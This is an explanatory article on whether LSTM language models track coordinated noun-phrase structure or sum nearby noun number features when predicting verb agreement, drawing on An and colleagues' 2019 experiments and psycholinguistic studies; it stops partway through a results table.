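# Do LSTM Language Models Represent Coordination Structure or Rely on Nearby Features?

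## Coordinated nouns, verb agreement and LSTM language models

In English the same string of words can belong to different grammatical structures, and the form of the next verb often depends on which structure it is. Take "the door and the window" in two unfinished sentences:

> I think that the door and the window are ...
>
> I fixed the door and the window is ...

In the first sentence, "the door and the window" is a plural phrase and the subject of "are". The same five words don't form a phrase in the second sentence because "the door" is the object of "fixed" and "the window" is the subject of a new clause with a singular verb, as in "I fixed the door and the window is still broken". Both nouns are singular in both sentences, so the nouns alone don't determine whether the verb should be singular or plural.

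A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward from word to word. Researchers can train one as a language model by having it predict each next word from the words before it, without giving it the grammatical structure of the sentences. To predict a verb, such a model may treat "the door and the window" as one plural phrase in some contexts and as the end of one clause and the start of another in others. Or it may only add up the number features of nearby nouns, which gives the right verb surprisingly often. An, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of Constituents in Neural Language Models*, built an experiment on these two contexts to distinguish between the possibilities.

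### Phrases, heads and agreement

A constituent is a group of words that forms a single unit in a sentence's tree structure. One kind of evidence for a constituent is that the whole group can appear where its separate words cannot. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "three parties from Brooklyn", which can come before the verb "arrive", although "from" alone cannot. This group is a noun phrase, a constituent built around at least one noun. A clause is a larger constituent, roughly a verb with its subject and whatever else the verb requires.

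Most noun phrases have a head, the central noun, which determines the grammatical properties of the whole phrase. In "the star near the moon is bright", the head is "star", and the verb agrees with it in number (singular or plural). The verb would still be "is" if the phrase were "the star near the moons", because "moons", though closer to the verb, is inside a modifier and does not affect agreement.

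Coordination joins two or more expressions, called conjuncts, with a word such as "and" or "or". In "the star and the moon are bright", two noun phrases form one coordinated noun phrase, which takes a plural verb even though no word in it is plural. If "near" replaces "and", the verb must be singular, as in "the star near the moon is bright". The plural is a phrase-level feature, meaning a property of the whole phrase, and An and colleagues chose coordination for this reason. The number of the phrase depends on the joining word as well as the conjuncts, since "the star or the moon" can take a singular verb.

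"And" is not particular about what it joins. Jurafsky and Martin write the possibilities as rules, of which two matter here:

- NP → NP and NP (two noun phrases form a larger noun phrase)
- S → S and S (two clauses form a larger clause)

The second rule describes clause coordination. Because both rules use the same word, one string can have more than one tree. The textbook case is "old men and women", in which "old" may apply to the whole coordination or only to "men".

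In the door-and-window sentences, the first verb does much of the work of choosing between the rules. "Think" can take a whole clause after it, and that clause needs a subject. "Fix" takes a noun phrase as its object and cannot take a clause. With brackets around the relevant constituents:

> I think that [the door and the window] are ...
>
> [I fixed the door] and [the window is ...]

Up to the word "window", the second sentence still has two valid analyses, because the speaker may have fixed both things and the sentence may be about to end. Only another verb rules out the noun-phrase coordination. A test that compares "is" with "are" after "window" therefore measures which form is more likely given that a new clause has begun, even if the model gives most of its probability to a full stop.

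### How an LSTM language model predicts a word

An LSTM operates on numbers, so each word must first be converted into a vector, a list of numbers. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, give a toy example in which "table" is (1, 2.5, 3), "desk" is the similar (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) and "dog" is the rather different (2.1, −3, 4). Training sets these numbers along with the network's other weights. A word-level model doesn't use spelling, so "window" and "windows" are separate vocabulary entries, and the network has to learn from their contexts that one is singular and the other plural. This seems to be relatively easy to learn. When Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained an LSTM to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, the main direction of variation among its noun vectors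 matched the singular–plural distinction almost perfectly.

The network processes the sentence from left to right. After word $t$, it predicts the next word from a vector called the hidden state, $h_t$. A simple recurrent network computes $h_t$ directly from $h_{t-1}$ and the vector of the new word, and in practice $h_t$ tends to hold information mostly about recent words. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the problem with "The flights the airline was canceling were full". "Was" is easy to predict because it comes right after its subject, "airline". "Were" is harder because its subject, "flights", is further back, and the singular noun "airline" comes between them.

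The LSTM's remedy is a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which serves as a longer-lasting memory, plus gates that control what enters it, what stays and what comes out. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in the 1990s with input and output gates only; Felix Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000, according to the survey *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023). Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, write the now usual version essentially as follows:

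$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + V_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate content)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{(new cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(new hidden state)}
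\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current word, and the $W$, $V$ and $b$ terms are learned weights. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each gate is therefore a list of multipliers between 0 and 1, one for each entry of the vector it scales, and these multipliers depend on the current word and the preceding context.

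A single entry of the cell state shows what this makes possible. Suppose that positive values in that entry happen to go with a plural subject, that the entry stands at 0.8, and that the next word is a singular noun whose candidate value is −0.9. With a forget gate of 0.95 and an input gate of 0.1, the new value is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.67, and the plural survives. With a forget gate of 0.05 and an input gate of 0.9 it is 0.04 − 0.81 = −0.77, and the new noun has overwritten the old one. The same noun can have either effect, depending on the gates. (Real networks need not store number so neatly in one place, though some turn out to have units that come close.)

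To predict the next word, the network computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, $z_t = D h_t + b_d$, where $D$ and $b_d$ are more learned weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$
p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}
$$

The model is trained on plain text, with no labels marking phrases or plural verbs. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. If the text contains "the door and the window are", the update makes "are" a bit more probable in contexts that produce similar hidden states.

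One English model recurs in this literature. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained it for *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, using text from a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It has two LSTM layers of 650 units each, and the lower layer's hidden state is the input to the upper layer. An and colleagues reused the model.

These equations have no built-in tree structure, such as a slot for a noun phrase or an operation that joins two phrases into a third. They keep no record of where a clause began unless training produces one, but they do allow such a record. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, proved this for strings of nested brackets, a simple kind of hierarchy, with $k$ types of bracket and at most $m$ open at once. To continue such a string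 correctly, a network has to track which brackets are open and in what order, much as a speaker has to track subjects that still need their verbs. The proof gives explicit weights with which the hidden state simulates a stack, a memory that adds and removes items at one end only. An LSTM needs no more than $3m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - m$ hidden units for this. With 100,000 bracket types and a depth of 3, that is 150 units, compared with 650 in each layer of the Wikipedia model.

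A depth of 3 is a reasonable choice because clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go deeper than that in natural language. However, the theorem concerns weights chosen by hand. Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs on bracket strings, with good results in a preliminary study, but bracket strings contain few patterns other than the nesting, while English text offers many simpler clues. To find out whether next-word training on English leads a network to represent anything like a tree, one has to examine the probabilities it produces or its internal activations.

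### Surprisal and plural expectation

The usual measure of how strongly a model predicts a word is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the word in its context:

$$
S(w) = -\log_2 p(w \mid \text{context})
$$

Surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a word with probability 1 has 0 bits. Apart from the base of the logarithm, a word's surprisal is its training loss, so training a language model lowers its average surprisal on the training text. Surprisal also correlates with how hard people find a word to process, which is one reason psycholinguists adopted it.

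For agreement the interesting quantity is a difference. An and colleagues define plural expectation as the surprisal of the singular verb minus the surprisal of the plural verb, both in the same context. It is positive when the model prefers the plural. Writing out the logarithms gives a simpler form:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{plural expectation} &= S(\text{singular}) - S(\text{plural})\\
&= -\log_2 p(\text{singular}) + \log_2 p(\text{plural})\\
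&= \log_2 \frac{p(\text{plural})}{p(\text{singular})}
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose that after "I think that the door and the window" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.06 and "is" a probability of 0.015. Their surprisals are about 4.06 and 6.06 bits, so the plural expectation is the difference, 2 bits. The ratio of the probabilities gives the same answer, since 0.06/0.015 = 4 and $\log_2 4 = 2$. Each further bit doubles the odds in favor of the plural. Equal probabilities give 0, and a value of −2 means that "is" is four times as probable as "are".

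The calculation ignores the remaining 92.5% of the probability in this example, which goes to other words. This is useful in the "fixed" sentence, where a model may well put most of its probability on the end of the sentence. But it also means that a large plural expectation doesn't show that the model predicts a verb at all. In the nonsense sentences that Gulordava and colleagues used, neither of the two candidate forms was ever the model's most probable next word.

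The softmax denominator drops out too. If $d_{\text{are}}$ and $d_{\text{is}}$ are the rows of $D$ for the two verbs, and $b_{\text{are}}$ and $b_{\text{is}}$ the corresponding entries of $b_d$, then

$$
\text{plural expectation} = \frac{(d_{\text{are}} - d_{\text{is}})\cdot h_t + b_{\text{are}} - b_{\text{is}}}{\ln 2}
$$

where $h_t$ is the top layer's hidden state just before the verb. So plural expectation is a weighted sum of hidden units. It does not follow that it is a weighted sum of the numbers of the nouns, because the gates have been multiplying and discarding information all the way through the sentence. A model that tracks phrases and a model that merely tallies nouns would both pass through this same last step.

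A single value can also mislead on its own, because singular subjects are more common than plural ones (68% to 32% in the Wikipedia data of Linzen and colleagues) and a model may favor one verb form for reasons unrelated to the sentence. Differences between matched sentences are more informative, especially when the sentences differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, or in the verb before the nouns.

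### Agreement as a test of syntax

Agreement became the standard test of syntax in these models between 2016 and 2018 because the right verb form depends on structure and test items are easy to collect, since any corpus has many present-tense verbs whose number is visible. In 2016 Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM specifically to predict verb number, and it made errors in only 0.83% of cases. But a version given only the common nouns got 95.8% right, so most sentences were too easy to reveal much. Sentences with attractors, nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb, were more informative. An example is "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are". When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the nouns-only version failed 46.4% of the time and the full LSTM about 6%. An LSTM that they trained only on next-word prediction did far worse, with 6.78% errors overall and below-chance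 accuracy on the hardest items, and they concluded that next-word training was not enough. Two years later Gulordava and colleagues got much better results from next-word training alone, which they attributed at least partly to careful tuning. They also replaced the content words with random ones, so that a model could not rely on meaning, such as the fact that dogs bark and neighborhoods do not. This lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 74.1% in English and from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian, where human subjects scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the altered ones. These results were good evidence that LSTMs had learned something about syntax from raw text, though not that they had mastered it. In a 2020 review, Linzen and Baroni noted that the models gave undue weight to the first noun of a sentence even when it was not the head of the subject.

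In the subject–verb tests, the verb agreed with a single noun. For "the keys to the cabinet are", a network could in principle pass by storing the number of "keys" and keeping it unchanged through "cabinet", as a forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 would do. That strategy would not work for "the door and the window are", where the verb is plural but neither noun is.

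## What hierarchical coordination structure is and what it predicts

Under the structural hypothesis, an LSTM gets the plural in "I think that the door and the window are" from the whole phrase. The hypothesis has three parts:

- The model groups "the door" and "the window" into one unit in contexts where they form one, and keeps them apart in contexts where they don't.
- It computes a single number for the unit from the conjuncts and the joining word together.
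- The unit's number controls the verb only when the unit is the verb's subject. When the subject is just "the window", the verb agrees with "the window", and the number of "the door" makes no difference.

A model could get only some of this right. For instance, it might form the plural phrase correctly but use its number to predict whatever verb comes next, and so favor "are" after "I fixed the door and the window".

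An and colleagues call the "think" sentences the control condition and the "fixed" sentences the critical condition. In labeled brackets, with VP for a verb phrase (a verb plus whatever completes it), the control tree is:

```
[S [NP I]
   [VP think that
       [S [NP [NP the door] and [NP the window] ]
          [VP are ... ] ] ] ]
```

and the critical tree is:

```
[S [S [NP I] [VP fixed [NP the door] ] ]
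   and
   [S [NP the window] [VP is ... ] ] ]
```

The smallest constituent that contains both nouns is a noun phrase in the control tree and the entire sentence in the critical tree.

### Where the plural comes from

Neither noun is the head of a coordinated noun phrase. Keung (2017), in *Distinct Mechanisms Underlie Attraction Errors and Variable Agreement with Coordination*, lists sentences that are evidence against treating "and" as the head with a built-in plural. "No linguist and no philosopher thinks that this is easy" has a singular verb. In "This boy and girl are dancing together", the same pair of nouns goes with both the singular "this" and the plural "are". In the critical condition, "and" is also compatible with a singular verb two words later. The plural therefore depends on what "and" joins, which a model has to determine as it processes the sentence.

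Linguists call combining the features of two conjuncts into one set "resolution". Lyskawa (2021), in *Coordination without Grammar-Internal Feature Resolution*, gives the example "You and me are best friends", where "you" and "me" differ in person but the verb can agree with only one person value. For number, the English rule for "and" looks simple, in that the result is plural whatever the conjuncts are. The main exception is a phrase that refers to a single person or thing, as in "The psychologist and the linguist is sitting at my table", said of one person with both jobs.

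That exception suggests that meaning plays a part. Keung follows the linguists Farkas and Zec, who hold that a coordinated phrase has no grammatical number of its own and gets one from the things it refers to. Lyskawa goes further and argues that resolution happens entirely outside the grammar, partly because speakers disagree so much about the result. The Polish for "A sister-in-law and a cake were already on their way" has two candidate verb forms, which differ in gender. Some speakers accept both, some strongly prefer one, and some accept neither.

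If Keung or Lyskawa is right, "computes the unit's number" does not describe a rule of syntax. This probably matters little for testing a language model, because even if the plural comes from counting referents, a reader must first know from the tree that the door and the window together make up the subject.

### Flat or binary branching

The control tree above is flat, with "the door", "and" and "the window" side by side under one node. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with hand-annotated trees, uses this format. Many syntacticians prefer binary branching, in which every node has at most two parts:

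```
flat:    [NP [NP the door] and [NP the window] ]
binary:  [NP [NP the door] [and [NP the window] ] ]
```

The contrast between the control and critical conditions doesn't depend on this choice. On either analysis, a phrase contains both nouns in the control condition and no such phrase exists in the critical condition. An and colleagues also ran a check on models that do learn from trees. They trained two recurrent neural network grammars, which build a tree as they generate the words, on the same 38,546 Penn Treebank sentences. One learned from the original flat annotation and the other from a version with an extra label for coordination. The two behaved much the same in the control and critical conditions. In simple sentences such as "The door and the window is/are", the extra label moved the model toward the plural and made the number of each noun count for less. (The check bears on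 labels more than on branching as such.)

Branching matters more for predicting which conjunct should have the greater influence. In the binary tree, the first conjunct is higher than the second. If a verb tended to agree with the highest noun available, "the door" would have more influence than "the window". In English, "the window" has more influence.

### What people do with "and" and "or"

Keung measured this in experiments that Keung and Adrian Staub later published as *Variable agreement with coordinate subjects is not a form of agreement attraction* (2018). Participants read the beginning of a sentence, such as "The maid and the butler", one word at a time at 400 milliseconds per word. Each noun was either singular or plural. Participants then pressed a key to choose between "is" and "are" or between "was" and "were". An and colleagues adapted their test sentences from this work.

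With "and", people mostly chose the plural. But in the first experiment, with 48 participants, they chose the singular close to 20% of the time when the second noun was singular. The second experiment, with 32 participants, showed the same pattern with fewer errors. For "or", *The puzzle of number agreement with disjunction* (Foppolo and Staub, 2020) describes a tendency for the verb to agree with the nearer noun and quotes approximate rates from Keung and Staub's task. The table shows both sets of figures. The columns in bits convert them to the scale of plural expectation, using people's choices in place of a model's probabilities.

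| Subject | "and": plural verb chosen | In bits | "or": plural verb chosen | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the maids ... the butlers | 98% | 5.6 | about 95% | 4.2 |
| the maid ... the butlers | 96% | 4.6 | about 80% | 2.0 |
| the maids ... the butler | 91% | 3.3 | about 40% | −0.6 |
| the maid ... the butler | 87% | 2.7 | about 20% | −2.0 |

The preference for the nearer noun with "or" may come partly from the procedure, since participants got feedback after each trial and the program marked agreement with the nearer noun as correct. But the feedback doesn't fully explain the preference, which also appeared in an earlier production experiment by Haskell and MacDonald, summarized by Foppolo and Staub. Speakers in that experiment used a singular verb 2% of the time after phrases like "the cat or the dogs" and 72% of the time after phrases like "the dogs or the cat". When the verb comes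 first, as in "Are the horses or the clock red?", it tends to agree with the first noun, which is then the nearer one.

Even when "or" joins two singular nouns, the correct verb number is unclear. Foppolo and Staub tracked readers' eye movements and found that a plural verb after "The lawyer or the accountant" did not reliably disrupt reading the way other agreement errors do. They conclude that English speakers' grammar doesn't prescribe a number here. "And" is therefore a better test of a model, since "or" provides no firm standard for judging its answers.

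The "and" figures affect how strict that test should be. An and colleagues reasoned that a model with human preferences should show little or no difference among the four combinations. But the people in Keung's experiment don't meet that standard either when measured on the scale of plural expectation, where their preference for the plural falls from 5.6 bits to 2.7. This comparison is rough, because the logarithm magnifies differences near 100% and because hurried key presses pooled over many people aren't equivalent to one model's probabilities. Still, the nearer noun influences people somewhat, though it never makes them prefer the singular.

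One might suspect that this influence is the familiar slip in "The key to the cabinets are", which psycholinguists call agreement attraction. Keung argues that it is something else, on several grounds:

- Attraction comes from plural nouns. In "The maid behind the butlers", the plural "butlers" raised the error rate by 12 percentage points, while a singular noun after a plural head had no comparable effect. With coordination, a singular noun causes the errors.
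- Adding words such as "laboring away" before the verb weakened the influence of a singular second conjunct. Similar additions made no reliable difference to attraction.
- In an eye-tracking experiment with 56 readers, a singular second conjunct slowed people down on a correct verb, as in "The maids and the butler are laboring". Attraction studies have generally not found that kind of disruption in correct sentences.

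Keung proposes that people search their memory for the subject when they reach the verb. The coordinated phrase only partly matches the search because it has no number of its own and is not an ordinary noun phrase. People therefore sometimes retrieve a single conjunct instead, more often the second because it is more recent. On this account, people build the coordinated phrase, but distance still affects the verb.

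Keung's first experiment also gives direct evidence that people compute a plural for the pair. After "The key to the lock and latch", where the correct verb is singular, participants chose the plural as often as they did when a plural noun replaced "lock and latch". No word in the phrase is plural, so the attraction must have come from "the lock and latch" as a unit. The singular "latch" next to the verb did not reduce it.

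### Agreement with the nearest conjunct in South Slavic

The South Slavic languages show a more extreme version of this distance effect in gender agreement. Willer Gold, Arsenijević and colleagues (2018), in *When linearity prevails over hierarchy in syntax*, ran the same experiment at six sites in Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia, with 30 speakers at each. Participants saw a sentence such as "The translation was authenticated by seal", then a new subject such as "requests and decisions", and had to say the sentence with the new subject. The word for "requests" is feminine, the word for "decisions" is neuter, and the participle must be marked for gender. Speakers could make it agree with the first noun or the second, or use the masculine plural as a default.

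When speakers chose between the two nouns, they favored the nearer by at least three to one at every site. In a separate rating task, people judged agreement with the nearer noun more acceptable than agreement with the farther one. Agreement with the nearer noun is too common and too acceptable to be a speech error.

The same researchers tested phrases like "the question that the listeners had asked", in which the last noun, "listeners", is inside a relative clause. Speakers overwhelmingly made the verb agree with the head, "question", whereas a nearest-noun rule would have made it agree with "listeners". Willer Gold and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a head in coordinated phrases like "requests and decisions". The tree doesn't single out one of those nouns to control agreement, so word order can determine which one does.

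So an effect of distance does not by itself rule out hierarchical structure, because a speaker or a model can build the coordinated phrase and still give the nearer conjunct more influence over the verb.

Willer Gold and colleagues also argue that the coordinated phrase must have a hierarchical internal structure. Speakers made the verb agree with the farther noun 14% of the time when the subject came before the verb, but only 3% of the time when it came after. They say a flat structure would predict equal rates because the farther noun is equally far from the verb in both orders. They call this evidence "incontrovertible", which seems too strong. The farther noun is mentioned first when the subject precedes the verb and second when it follows, so a general advantage for the first noun would produce the same asymmetry without any hierarchy.

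Willer Gold and colleagues' results also concern only gender, since every noun in their coordination experiments was plural. They expect number to behave more regularly because two singular things always add up to a plurality. The evidence of a distance effect for number in English comes from Keung.

### How readers interpret a noun after "and"

The critical condition is also difficult because it requires recognizing that "and" has started a new clause, and readers tend to assume at first that it hasn't. Hoeks, Hendriks and colleagues (2006), in *Processing the noun phrase versus sentence coordination ambiguity*, studied sentences that begin like "The thief shot the jeweller and the cop". Here "the cop" may be a second object of "shot" or the subject of a new clause, as in "the cop panicked".

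The first study of this ambiguity, by Lyn Frazier in 1987, used Dutch sentences such as "Piet kissed Marie and her sister too" and "Piet kissed Marie and her sister laughed". Readers took 1,222 milliseconds over the last word in the first version and 1,596 in the second. Hoeks and colleagues point out that this difference is hard to interpret, because the second version describes two events and readers may need extra time to connect them. In one of Frazier's items, for example, the two events were somebody serving the pea soup and the quiche Lorraine going wrong.

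A cleaner comparison keeps the words the same and adds a comma after "jeweller", which rules out the joint object. *Processing coordinated structures in context* (2002) used this method and still found that readers slowed down at the verb or just after it when there was no comma. The 2006 experiment tracked the eye movements of 26 students. Without the comma, they took 51 milliseconds longer to get past the words after the verb, counting any rereading of earlier words. When the second noun made no sense as an object, as in "Jasper sands the board and the carpenter scrapes the paint", the difference was 5 milliseconds and not reliable, though a small delay remained at the verb itself. People can fix windows as well as doors, so "I fixed the door and the window" resembles the harder sentences. Readers very likely take the two nouns as one object until the next verb shows otherwise, and then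 recover after a short delay.

It's less clear why readers have this preference. Frazier's explanation was that they choose the simpler tree, while Hoeks, Vonk and Schriefers argued that they expect a sentence to have only one topic. Frequency is another possible explanation, but whether it predicts the preference depends on which uses are counted. Among 1,000 uses of the Dutch word for "and" in a newspaper, Hoeks and colleagues found that 46% joined noun phrases and only 10% joined clauses. But most of the coordinated noun phrases were subjects or followed prepositions. Coordinated objects made up just 6% of the uses, compared with up to 9% for clauses with different subjects, so these narrower counts don't favor the object reading.

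This preference gives no reason to expect "are" in the critical condition. If the door and the window are both objects of "fixed", the phrase isn't a subject, so when a verb follows, only the clause reading is possible. The structural hypothesis therefore predicts a singular verb even for a reader who strongly expected the sentence to end. This prediction comes from the grammar, not from the reading studies, which measured how long people took to read correct verbs and did not compare singular with plural forms.

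### The predictions for each context

In the control condition, a strict version of the hypothesis predicts the same positive plural expectation for all four combinations of nouns. A version that allows for the distance effect seen in people also predicts positive values for all four, but lower ones when the second noun is singular. In the critical condition, only the second noun should determine the sign, and changing "door" to "doors" should have no effect. If the first noun did have an effect, that would count against the hypothesis. Distance could not explain the effect, because the first noun is farther from the verb and outside its subject.

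Only the combinations with a singular second noun can separate the two contexts, since "the windows" calls for "are" under either tree.

| Nouns joined by "and" | Control: "I think that ..." (subject: both nouns) | Critical: "I fixed ..." (subject: second noun only) |
|---|---|---|
| the doors and the windows | are (positive plural expectation) | are (positive) |
| the door and the windows | are (positive) | are (positive) |
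| the doors and the window | are (positive) | is (negative) |
| the door and the window | are (positive) | is (negative) |

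## What a bag of nearby features is and what it predicts

A model could choose the right verb in most of these sentences without grouping words into phrases. An and colleagues call the simplest strategy of this kind a "bag of features". The features are whether each noun is singular or plural, and "bag" is the usual term in computational linguistics for a collection whose order doesn't count. If a model uses this strategy, its expectation of a plural verb after nouns joined by a word such as "and" rises in proportion to the number of plural nouns, regardless of syntactic context.

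An and colleagues use a bag of nearby features to explain results in which the later noun has more influence than the earlier one, but a literal bag has no order. The phrase therefore has to cover several rules that make different predictions.

### Three rules that ignore the syntactic context

Let $E$ be the plural expectation in bits. Let $a$ be +1 if the first noun is plural and −1 if it is singular, and define $b$ the same way for the second noun. The weights $w$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are positive numbers.

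- Unordered count: $E = k + w(a + b)$. All that matters is how many of the nouns are plural.
- Weighted sum: $E = k + w_1 a + w_2 b$, with $w_1 < w_2$. Both nouns matter, and the one nearer the verb matters more.
- Nearest-noun rule: $E = w b$. The verb agrees with the last noun before it.

The constant $k$ is a preference that doesn't depend on the nouns. It could come from the general frequency of the two verb forms, or from the word "and" itself. (If the expectation were strictly proportional to the number of plural nouns, $k$ would equal $2w$, and two singular nouns would give exactly 0.)

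The table shows what the rules predict for some invented weights. No model has these particular values.

| Nouns | Unordered count: 2 + 2.25(a + b) | Weighted sum: 2 + 1.5a + 3b | Nearest-noun rule: 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| the doors and the windows | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| the door and the windows | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| the doors and the window | 2 | 0.5 | −3 |
| the door and the window | −2.5 | −2.5 | −3 |

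In this example, the weighted sum makes the plural about 90 times as probable as the singular after two plural nouns, and the singular nearly 6 times as probable as the plural after two singular nouns. With one noun of each kind, the plural preference is strong (3.5 bits) in one order and almost absent (0.5 bits) in the other. The unordered count gives the same value for both orders, so comparing the two mixed combinations can distinguish the rules.

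A weighted sum also implies that each noun has the same effect whatever the other noun is. In the example, making the first noun plural always adds 3 bits, which multiplies the odds of the plural by 8, and making the second noun plural always adds 6 bits, which multiplies them by 64. In general:

$$
E(\text{pl, pl}) - E(\text{sg, pl}) = E(\text{pl, sg}) - E(\text{sg, sg})
$$

This equation matters because a weighted sum can fit most results fairly well. It has three adjustable numbers, and an experiment with two nouns yields only four averages. It can even look like an unordered count if the weights are nearly equal, or like the nearest-noun rule if $w_1$ and $k$ are close to 0. A good fit also doesn't show that a model behaves differently from people. Keung's figures for "and" fit a sum with a constant of 4.05 and weights of 0.4 and 1.05 to within about 0.1 bits, but the constant is larger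 than the two weights together, so the total never becomes negative.

None of the formulas has a term for the verb before the nouns, so each rule predicts the same four values after "I think that" as after "I fixed". These contexts require different verbs whenever the second noun is singular, so each rule must be wrong in one of them. Two contexts and four noun combinations give eight cases, and no rule of this kind can get more than six right.

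The nearest-noun rule gets six right. It fails only on "I think that the doors and the window" and "I think that the door and the window", and it is right on every "fixed" sentence. So success on the "fixed" sentences alone would be weak evidence that a model represents coordination structure.

### Why an LSTM might learn such a rule

These rules work well in ordinary text. Linzen and Baroni point out that in the overwhelming majority of English sentences, the head of the subject is also the most recent noun before the verb. A model that learned to match the verb to the most recent noun would make few mistakes in training, so it would have little pressure to learn a better rule.

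Some early LSTMs tended to rely on nearby features. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues tested a very large language model that Jozefowicz and colleagues had built at Google, and found it highly sensitive to recent nouns unrelated to the verb. On the harder sentences, it made more than five times as many mistakes as a small LSTM that Linzen's team had trained specifically to predict verb number. The small LSTM's error rate rose gradually as more nouns of the wrong number came between subject and verb, reaching 17.6% with four of them, as one would expect if each noun contributes a little to the total. But a pure nearest-noun rule would have failed on all of these sentences, and the nouns-only version failed on as many as 84%, so the full model was also using other words.

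The LSTM's equations also make a weighted sum easy to compute. Suppose the cell state starts at zero. Substituting the cell-state equation into itself over and over gives

$$
c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1}\right) \odot i_j \odot \tilde{c}_j
$$

The cell state is a sum with one term for each word so far. Each term is the candidate content at that word, scaled by the input gate at that word and by every forget gate since. If the forget gate for some entry always had the same value $f$, a noun $d$ words back would have its term multiplied by $f^d$, so nearer nouns would count for more. In the invented example, "door" comes three words before "window" and counts half as much, so $f^3$ must be 1/2, which makes $f$ about 0.79. With that value, a noun 50 words back would count about one hundred-thousandth as much as the latest one.

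The gates in a real LSTM vary with the words, which could let a trained LSTM do better than a fixed sum. But if training never makes the gates respond to context, the LSTM computes roughly a fixed sum.

More recent work suggests that agreement with the nearest noun can be a stage of learning. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) followed transformers, the architecture that has largely replaced LSTMs, through their training. It tested ten differently initialized copies of each model, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know". At first the models favored the more frequent verb form in all conditions, such as "is" over "are". Then, roughly between training steps 128 and 512, they began to favor the form that agreed with the noun just before the verb. Accuracy rose sharply when a plural subject was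 followed by a plural noun, but fell when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun. After that, accuracy improved in all conditions.

In terms of the formulas, the models seem to have learned $k$ first, then $w_2$, and only later how to use the first noun. (All of these sentences had the second noun inside a modifier, so the study doesn't show whether coordination follows the same course.)

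Summing number features is also an old idea in the study of human speech. Lorimor et al. (2018), in *Agreement With Conjoined NPs*, describe a 2005 model by Eberhard and colleagues that adds up number information from the nouns and determiners to get a value for the noun phrase, then combines that value with information from the meaning. That sum covers only the words of one phrase, whereas a bag of features sums over any nearby nouns.

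### The models and the single-noun baseline

An and colleagues tested five English and four French models in 2019. The plain LSTMs learned from raw text. The ActionLSTM and the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG) learned from annotated parses. The ActionLSTM predicts the steps for building a bracketed tree.

| Language | Model | Training text | Approximate size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | LSTM | Penn Treebank | 1 million |
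| English | ActionLSTM | Penn Treebank | 1 million |
| English | RNNG | Penn Treebank | 1 million |
| English | LSTM | Wikipedia | 90 million |
| English | LSTM | One Billion Word benchmark | 800 million |
| French | LSTM | French Treebank | 0.5 million |
| French | ActionLSTM | French Treebank | 0.5 million |
| French | RNNG | French Treebank | 0.5 million |
| French | LSTM | part of the frWaC web corpus | 138 million |

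The researchers trained the two small LSTMs, which have 256 units per layer, and the frWaC model, which has 400. They took the Wikipedia model from Gulordava and colleagues. The One Billion Word model is the one by Jozefowicz and colleagues that had done poorly in 2016.

A model can't be expected to work out the number of "the door and the windows" if it gets the number of "windows" wrong. The first experiment therefore used subjects with just one noun, such as "The window is/are" and "The windows is/are". In all nine models, plural expectation was positive after a plural noun and negative after a singular one, even in the French models trained on only half a million tokens. Any later failure must therefore come from how a model combines nouns.

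### Two nouns joined by "and" or "or"

The next experiment used coordinated subjects at the start of a sentence, as in "The door and the windows is/are". The English test had 37 items. Each item had eight versions of the subject, with each noun singular or plural and either "and" or "or" between them. Half of the measurements used "is" and "are", and half used "was" and "were". The French test had 24 items, with "et" or "ou" between the nouns and the verb forms "va" and "vont" ("goes" and "go"). The two nouns in a French item always had the same gender, to keep gender from interfering.

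When the second noun was plural, every English model preferred the plural verb, with "and" as well as "or". The differences appeared when the second noun was singular:

| English model | the doors and the window | the door and the window | the doors or the window | the door or the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Penn Treebank) | no plural preference | no plural preference | no plural preference | singular |
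| ActionLSTM | plural | no plural preference | plural | singular |
| RNNG | no plural preference | no plural preference | no plural preference | singular |
| LSTM (Wikipedia) | plural | plural | plural | singular |
| LSTM (One Billion Word) | no plural preference | no plural preference | no plural preference | singular |

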